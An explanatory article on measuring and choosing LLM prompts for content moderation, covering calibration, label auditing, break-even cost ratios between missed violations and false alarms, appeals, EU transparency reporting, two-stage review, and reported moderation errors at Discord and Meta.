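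*Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 out of 100 for 68.4% of its answers to general test questions. Recalibrating such scores wouldn't separate posts with the same stated confidence, because they would all get the same new score.

For every model that Hu ranked, stated confidence matched the actual share of correct answers better than token probabilities did. But a developer who has to hold false alarms to 0.5% needs finely spaced scores more than accurate percentages. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a finer score based on the probabilities of the digits in the stated number, but computing it also requires access to token probabilities.

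Asking several times can produce a graded score with any model. Sun and colleagues combined the answers to ten paraphrases or ten sub-questions, which usually gave over a hundred score levels but required ten times as many calls. The effect on ranking was uneven. With paraphrases, Llama-3.1-8B's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on one dataset and fell from 0.94 to 0.79 on another. Paraphrasing also changes the prompt being tested. A developer comparing two exact wordings should therefore run each one unchanged several times, with a setting that allows some randomness, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score.

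### When the reference labels are doubtful

These counts are accurate only if the labels are right. Some apparent false alarms are violations that the annotators missed, and others occur because the annotators followed a different policy from the one in the prompt. In the study of wording, intent and instructions by Zhang and colleagues, the same text can have a different correct label under each of three rules. Such mismatches are likely with public datasets. *HatePRISM* (2025) surveyed 38 papers that introduced hate speech datasets and found that 66% gave a clear definition of hate speech and only three referred to any platform's rules.

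Halterman and Keith (2026) explain in *What is a protest anyway?* that language models make this problem easy to overlook because they return plausible labels even for a vague category, whereas human annotators ask what it covers. Their example is the word "protest", which four research projects define differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes violence by protesters, so it could count a crowd smashing shop windows as a protest, but ACLED, a conflict database, would not because it excludes such violence.

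Halterman and Keith distinguish errors in applying a definition from errors caused by gaps in the definition. In their simulations, a more accurate model reduced the random variation in the results but couldn't remove the bias from a definition that didn't specify whether violent events count. Comparing the model with human labels didn't help either, because the humans had used the same incomplete definition. Similarly, if a moderation policy doesn't specify whether quoted slurs are allowed, changing the model or threshold can't settle the question.

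To test for such gaps, they suggest having two experts work separately with only the written definition. The experts should agree almost perfectly. They limit this test to questions that have a single right answer once the definition is complete, and some moderation questions may never meet that condition. Agreement alone isn't proof, since, as Tian and colleagues point out, people can consistently make the same mistake.

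#### A blind re-labelling check

The developer can combine this test with a check of the labels. Two people who know the policy receive a shuffled set of posts and the exact policy text from the prompt, but not the original labels, the model's verdicts or its explanations. They mark each post as a violation, harmless or undecided by the policy, and a third person settles disagreements. If the policy doesn't decide a post, the policy text needs to change, and the post shouldn't count as a model error.

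The reviewers also need to see posts where the model's decision matched the original label. If they see only the disagreements, every label they correct improves the model's score, and they won't find violations that both the annotators and the model missed.

Suppose a prompt flags 60 of 5,000 posts labelled harmless, an apparent false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Reviewers find that 20 of the 60 are violations. They also check 500 of the 4,940 unflagged posts and find two violations, which suggests about 20 among the 4,940. The corrected false-alarm rate is 40 out of about 4,960 harmless posts, or 0.8%. The prompt missed about 20 violations that nobody had counted, so its recall needs correcting too.

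Hu used two AI models for a similar check of 150 items, and both agreed closely with the benchmark labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87). AI review is cheaper than hiring experts, but models often make the same errors, so an AI reviewer may confirm the tested model's mistakes. Expert review doesn't always produce clear answers either. Dobi and colleagues report that experts at Pinterest usually find the model's false alarms borderline and rarely find them plainly benign.

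### Choosing a prompt on held-out posts

A developer who tries many prompts and keeps the best will overestimate how good it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true recall of 70%, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 200 violating posts. By chance alone, the highest measured recall will be about 75% on average. If the prompts are all tested on the same posts, the overestimate is usually smaller, because they tend to miss the same ones, but it doesn't disappear.

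McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) show in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* that the effects of changing a prompt can be unpredictable. They tested six open models on four political science tasks with three prompts: a standard one, one that told the model to act as an expert, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Llama 3.1 judged how close speeches made climate change seem, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with step-by-step reasoning and fell to 0.23 with the expert role. On economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47.

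They therefore recommend treating every prompt revision as tuning and splitting the labelled data into three parts. The developer takes any examples in the prompt from the training part, compares prompts on the validation part, and runs the chosen prompt once on the test part. If the developer revises the prompt after seeing the test result, the test posts become validation data and the developer needs a new test set. The alternative is to give the model exactly the instructions that the human annotators had and leave them unchanged.

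McLaren and colleagues think a few hundred labelled documents are typically enough for a first comparison of models. That number is reasonable for their tasks but far too small to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A moderation team could use a small set to discard weak prompts and save a large one for the last two candidates.

### Retesting after every model update

A test result applies only to the model version tested. Recall, for example, fell between two versions of GPT-3.5. Dobi and colleagues keep the model version fixed where the provider allows it and repeat the test on expert-labelled posts at every update. The developer should record the exact version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the threshold with each result so that the test can be repeated.

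Tian and colleagues regularly run two checks to help find out why results change. In one, they rerun the same model and prompt on the same posts, so a different result indicates a technical fault or an unannounced change in the system. In the other, they test on newly collected posts. If results worsen only on the new posts, the content has probably changed. When the policy changes, experts relabel the old posts under the new rules, because the previous labels would count correct verdicts as errors.

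The developer also needs to reset the threshold after a model update. A threshold of 0.8 that kept false alarms to 0.5% with one model version may produce many more with the next, even if the new version is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. The developer can find the new threshold by running the updated model on the stored harmless posts and sorting their scores again.

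## Weighing missed harm against wrongful flags

Testing shows how many more violations a detailed prompt catches and how many more harmless posts it flags. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which testing can't measure. But a developer can work out how bad a miss would have to be, compared with a false alarm, for the detailed prompt to be the better choice.

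### The break-even ratio

Let p be prevalence, R recall and FA the false-alarm rate. C_miss is the cost of one miss and C_false the cost of one false alarm, and correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected cost per post is then

p(1 − R) × C_miss + (1 − p)FA × C_false

Suppose a new prompt raises recall by ΔR and the false-alarm rate by ΔFA. Per post, it saves pΔR × C_miss and adds (1 − p)ΔFA × C_false. The prompt that flags more is therefore better when

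C_miss ÷ C_false > (1 − p)ΔFA ÷ (pΔR)

The right-hand side is the number of extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. In the worked example with 10,000 posts, ΔR is 0.18 and ΔFA is 0.015.

| Prevalence | Extra violations caught | Extra false alarms | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | about 150 | about 83 |
| 1% | 18 | about 148 | 8.25 |
| 10% | 180 | 135 | 0.75 |

At 10% prevalence, the detailed prompt is worth using even if a miss is slightly less harmful than a false alarm. At 0.1%, it is worth using only if a miss is more than 83 times as harmful. The detailed prompt could therefore be the better of the two for a queue of posts that users have reported, but the worse one for a general feed.

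At 1% prevalence, the developer only has to judge whether one missed violation is worse than about eight wrongful flags, without measuring either harm exactly. A missed violation is probably not that bad for spam, but it almost certainly is for credible threats of violence. A policy that covers both needs a separate calculation for each, since an average of the two harms would be wrong for both.

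The break-even ratio is also uncertain because it depends on a recall gain measured on only 100 violating posts. In the earlier comparison of the two prompts, 21 of those posts were newly caught and 3 were newly missed. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 9 to 27 percentage points, which corresponds to break-even ratios from 5.5 to 16.5.

### The matching threshold for a single post

If the model gives each post a probability P of being a violation, the developer can apply the same reasoning post by post. Flagging costs (1 − P) × C_false on average, and leaving the post alone costs P × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

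P > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 8.25 times as bad as a wrongful flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ 9.25, or about 10.8%. At 1% prevalence, the detailed prompt's extra flags have this same precision, since about 18 in 166 are correct. The break-even ratio is the same rule applied to a batch of flags.

The threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of posts with a score of 20% are violations. Scores calibrated on a balanced test set are far too high for real traffic. A score of 90% on such a set means odds of 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, those odds shrink by a factor of 99 to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. A developer with a threshold of 10.8% should not flag that post.

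### What happens after the flag

C_false depends mostly on what the platform does with a flagged post. The following values are invented, in arbitrary units, and only their rough order matters. The benefit is the harm the action prevents when the post is a violation, and it replaces C_miss in the formula.

| Action | Benefit if the post is a violation | Cost if the post is harmless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
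| Human review before anything else happens | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Reduced reach | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| Removal | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Account ban | 20 | 200 | 91% |
| Report to police | 50 | 2,000 | 98% |

Each threshold compares the action with doing nothing, but the threshold for a harsher action rises when a milder one is available. Removal prevents one more unit of harm than human review because it happens at once, but it is 9.5 units worse when the post is acceptable. Removing a post without review is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it breaks the rules is above 9.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 90%. A system that answers only yes or no can't support several thresholds, so a prompt that flags readily may suit a review queue but not automatic bans.

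In July 2026, flags meant to trigger a mild action on the chat platform Discord triggered a harsh one instead. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the platform's safety system had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users for images such as chessboards and *Minecraft* inventories. One user said Discord had labelled a *Minecraft* screenshot as child sexual abuse material and suspended the account permanently.

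The system compares uploaded images with known illegal ones. Discord acknowledged that such matching produces false alarms, so a match was supposed to pause uploads until a person had looked at the image. According to a report from the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026), one bug made the system ban the account immediately, and another kept the ban in place after a reviewer had cleared the image. In effect, a matching rule loose enough for a temporary pause was being used to ban accounts permanently. The errors had gone on since May. Discord restored all the accounts.

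Bans that depend on repeated violations are also more sensitive to the false-alarm rate than single removals. Suppose a platform bans anyone with three flagged posts in a year, and a user writes 100 harmless posts. If errors are independent and nobody appeals, the short prompt's false-alarm rate of 0.5% gives that user a 1.4% chance of a wrongful ban. The detailed prompt's false-alarm rate of 2% is four times as high, but it raises the chance of a wrongful ban more than twentyfold, to 32%.

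### Review capacity and appeals

Checking a flagged post takes little effort, but false alarms can keep reviewers from reaching real violations when there are too many flags to check. Suppose the 10,000 posts arrive every day and the platform's reviewers can check 150. The short prompt flags about 110 posts, so the reviewers can check them all and find 60 violations. The detailed prompt flags 276. If the reviewers check 150 of those at random, they find only about 42 violations, fewer than with the short prompt, even though the short prompt missed more.

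Reviewing the highest-scored posts first avoids this. In the worked example, the two prompts separate violating from harmless posts equally well, so the 150 highest-scored posts would contain about 67 violations with either. Once the queue is full, another false alarm also leaves a reviewer without time to check a violation.

Appeals only partly correct false alarms. If half of the people wrongly affected appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 60% of the wrongful decisions still stand. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of precision, because some people and groups appeal far more often than others. Davy gives the example of a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level while successful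 appeals more than doubled, which suggests more wrongful removals but doesn't show how many.

An appeal is most useful when someone new reviews the case. Google researchers Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, advise against sending an appeal to the language model that made the original decision. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, cites a *New York Times* report about a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta flagged their accounts for fraud. An automated appeal failed a week later, and they were told they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

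Even a successful appeal can come too late. In *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, Carbonaro (2026) reports that a week before the US midterm elections, Meta suspended an Instagram page that the Florida Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters, while her campaign was posting from a rally. The notice gave her until April 2027 to appeal. The page was back by early the next morning, after the rally had ended.

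### Who bears the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 harmless posts in the example come from people who often use reclaimed slurs, and the detailed prompt wrongly flags 8% of their posts. The overall rate would still be 2% if the prompt flagged 1.3% of the other harmless posts. The group would then receive 40% of the false alarms despite writing only 10% of the harmless posts. If its members also appealed less often, their share of the wrongful decisions that stand would be even higher.

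The cost formula adds up the harm from errors without regard to who bears it. A developer can calculate false-alarm rates separately for each group and set a ceiling for the worst-affected one. Recall needs the same breakdown, because the people whose posts a hate speech prompt wrongly flags may also be the people whom hate speech targets. A limit on false alarms that exposes them to more abuse would not clearly help them. A better fix is a prompt, or extra information about the post, that helps the model distinguish hate speech from wrongly flagged posts more reliably.

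### When a miss may cost a life

The formula supports flagging on weak evidence when a missed post could lead to a death, because a death is irreversible and a platform can restore a removed post. Thomas and colleagues allow for this in emergencies, suggesting that a platform might temporarily let a model act on its own after an incident, even if that means low precision and more appeals.

Suppose one post in 100,000 is a credible threat to kill, and the detailed prompt has the same advantage in recall and disadvantage in false alarms as before. It would then produce about 8,300 extra false alarms for each extra threat it catches. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post, that is about 70 hours of reading. If one in a hundred of the extra threats caught would otherwise have led to a death, saving a life takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of one person's full-time work. Many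 people would consider that much work justified.

If each flag instead sends the police to someone's door, saving one life would involve about 830,000 wrongful visits, some of which could end in injury or death. The severity of the harm justifies a low threshold for mild actions, but a harsh action needs strong evidence even when lives are at stake. Human review isn't always mild either, because having a stranger read a private conversation is itself a harm.

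### The free-expression case

Davy connects precision with freedom of expression and recall with users' safety. Critics of over-flagging argue that platforms tend to undervalue freedom of expression. A missed threat that ends in a killing makes headlines, while thousands of wrongful removals, each of one person's post, attract little notice. Each removal also harms the people who would have read the post. Some people will avoid a subject after seeing others punished for raising it, and counts of false alarms don't include the posts they decide not to write.

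This objection also applies to serious categories of harm. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026), of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, begin their case for more accountability with leaked Meta documents on errors by the company's detectors for terrorist content. Journalists, researchers and victims also write about terrorism, so a low threshold can flag their posts too, though few people would object to one in principle.

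The harm from wrongful action is easier to see during election campaigns. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, at the height of a national day of action. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and No Kings couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). Meta called the suspension an error. Its spokesman first said posting very frequently can trigger automated systems. The next day he said Meta's network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, in *Fortune*).

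Wallace also describes a dispute in Brazil, where President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The electoral court ordered equal treatment under threat of a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000), and federal prosecutors later sued the company. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

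The Oversight Board (2026), an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, issued a statement on both cases. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board said Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error and asked why the accounts weren't in Cross-Check, a Meta programme that gives prominent civic and political accounts extra human review. In the formula, this amounts to assigning those accounts a higher C_false. The drawback is that a small business or a local campaigner doesn't get the same protection.

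These reports are evidence of the harm false alarms do, but none of them links a wrongful action to a detailed prompt. Discord's system matched images, and neither of Meta's explanations for the No Kings suspension involves a written policy that a model applied to posts. Meta also said that its older tools, not its newer ones, had banned the five accounts in the *New York Times* report.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

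The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turns this into a template. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with separate rows for each moderation system. They must also explain how they calculated the figures and, where possible, how errors vary across groups such as demographic categories. Reporting the false-alarm rate is optional, as it is listed among further indicators that platforms may describe. A separate section covers complaints and how many decisions the platform reversed.

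The DSA's reporting template requires precision and recall for automated systems. Davy, who argues that the DSA asks mostly for counts of removals and appeals, is therefore too pessimistic in saying that the basic reports are unlikely to include them. But Davy's broader complaint holds up, because the template lets platforms choose which items they test and who decides the right answer.

The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms, five of which appear here. If all three published figures describe the same items, they also determine what share of those items were violations:

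violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | below about 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

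YouTube's figures mean that a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. TikTok's imply that flagging every item in its test set would have given about 96% precision, so its 97.6% is weak evidence of how often the system flags harmless posts. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. The template's wording may be one reason for such results. A platform that tests only content it has already removed will find mostly violations, and it can't measure recall without sampling what it left up.

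The breakdown by language was patchy too. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The largest platforms report every six months, so one figure may average the results of several prompts and model versions. Even a complete report therefore wouldn't show the effect of a longer prompt. To show that, a platform would have to publish recall and the false-alarm rate before and after the change, measured on the same posts.

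### A broad first pass and a narrower check

A platform can avoid part of the trade-off by using two stages. The first prompt flags content readily, and a second, stricter check reviews only the flagged content. The platform acts only on content that both stages flag.

In the worked example, the detailed prompt flags 78 violating posts and 198 harmless ones. Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 80% of the false ones.

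| | Short prompt alone | Detailed prompt alone | Detailed prompt, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 60 | 78 | 74 |
| False flags | about 50 | 198 | about 40 |
| Precision | about 55% | about 28% | about 65% |

The two-stage system catches more violations than the short prompt and raises fewer false alarms, so it is better however we weigh the two errors. The second check adds little expense because it runs on only 276 of the 10,000 posts. If it costs ten times as much per post as the first pass, the total cost rises by about 28%.

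The first pass limits recall because the 22 violations it missed never reach the second check. A broad prompt is therefore sensible for the first stage, provided that its flags have no consequences until the second check is complete.

#### Errors that both stages share

The 80% in this example has to be the share of the first stage's false flags that the check removes. The first stage has already filtered out the easy cases, so most of what reaches the check is quotation, dark humour and other posts that look like violations, and the check may misjudge them too. A developer who tests the check on ordinary harmless posts may find that it clears 98% of them and expect only four of the 198 false flags to remain, an estimate that could be too low.

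Suppose half of the 198 false flags are news reports that quote slurs, and the check removes only 20% of those but 80% of the rest. About 99 false flags then remain instead of 40, and precision falls from 65% to 43%. In the worst case, the check keeps 95% of both false and correct flags. That would be worse than no check, since it would leave 188 false flags and lose four correct ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models often share their most confident mistakes, so using a different model at the second stage may help less than asking a different question or providing more information. The second-stage model could be given the whole conversation, or asked only whether the author endorses the words. It should not be given the first stage's verdict and explanation, which might lead it to agree. To measure the benefit, the developer should run the check on a labelled sample of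 posts that the first stage has flagged.

### Google's trial with human raters

Thomas and colleagues tested a design of this kind in 2024, with Google's PaLM 2 as the first stage and human raters as the second. The raters reviewed posts that users had reported under more than twenty policies, and about 90% of the reports were wrong. The model's task was to clear harmless posts so that the raters could focus on the rest.

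The researchers had found that long policies made the model less accurate. In an earlier test with the same model, putting four policies with 40 clauses into one prompt lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 percentage points compared with giving each policy its own prompt. For the trial, they therefore shortened and broadened every clause. A rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race might become a rule against mentioning a person's race at all. The less detailed prompt was meant to flag more, because removing conditions from a rule widens it.

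Over 30 days, the model classified 2,700 reported posts without affecting what happened to them. At a recall of 95.1%, it could have removed 41.5% of the posts from the queue. If 10% of the posts were violations, the model would have wrongly cleared about 13 of the 270 violations. It would have correctly cleared about 1,100 of the 2,430 harmless posts and flagged the rest, which is more than half. That false-alarm rate would be far too high for automatic removal, but here each false alarm would only send a post to a rater who would have had to read it anyway.

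The live result was much weaker than the laboratory result. In the laboratory, the model had cleared 85% to 99% of harmless comments at about the same recall, using balanced sets of comments, a separate prompt for each policy, and similar past cases as examples. The broader wording explains some of the gap. Another likely reason is that every harmless post in the live queue had provoked someone to report it.

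Balanced sets also made the model's automatic flags look more precise. Thomas and colleagues calculated that the model could act alone on 49% to nearly 100% of violations, depending on the policy, with a precision of 95%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same in a queue where 10% of posts were violations, that precision would fall to about 68%.

In a second trial, the model highlighted words that might break a policy, and the raters made the decision. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in the time they took. The rise in both suggests that the highlights helped the raters tell violating posts from acceptable ones, and didn't simply make them more willing to flag. However, the raters were volunteers, and the trial compared their results with their own work from the previous two weeks, so practice or a different mix of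 posts may explain some of the gain.

Thomas and colleagues also proposed using models in two stages, first with a short prompt covering all policies and then with a detailed prompt for a single policy. They didn't test this arrangement.

### Newer deployments

Meta has since gone further than the Google trial. Wallace, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June 2026 language models handled about half of the review requests that used to go to human reviewers, and that Meta aimed to reach 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. This could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, although the company disputes that cost is the reason for the change.

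In Google's trial, a person would have reviewed a wrong flag from the model before it affected any user. Where a model replaces the reviewer, C_false rises to the full harm of a wrongful removal or ban, and the threshold for flagging should rise with it. Meta also said in March that AI would handle more of the appeals. If the models that decide appeals make the same errors as the models that made the original decisions, appeals will correct fewer of those errors.

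Meta's figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found don't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because the mistakes figure may combine misses with wrongful removals. To apply the cost formula, an outsider would need separate changes in the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each kind of violation and each resulting action.
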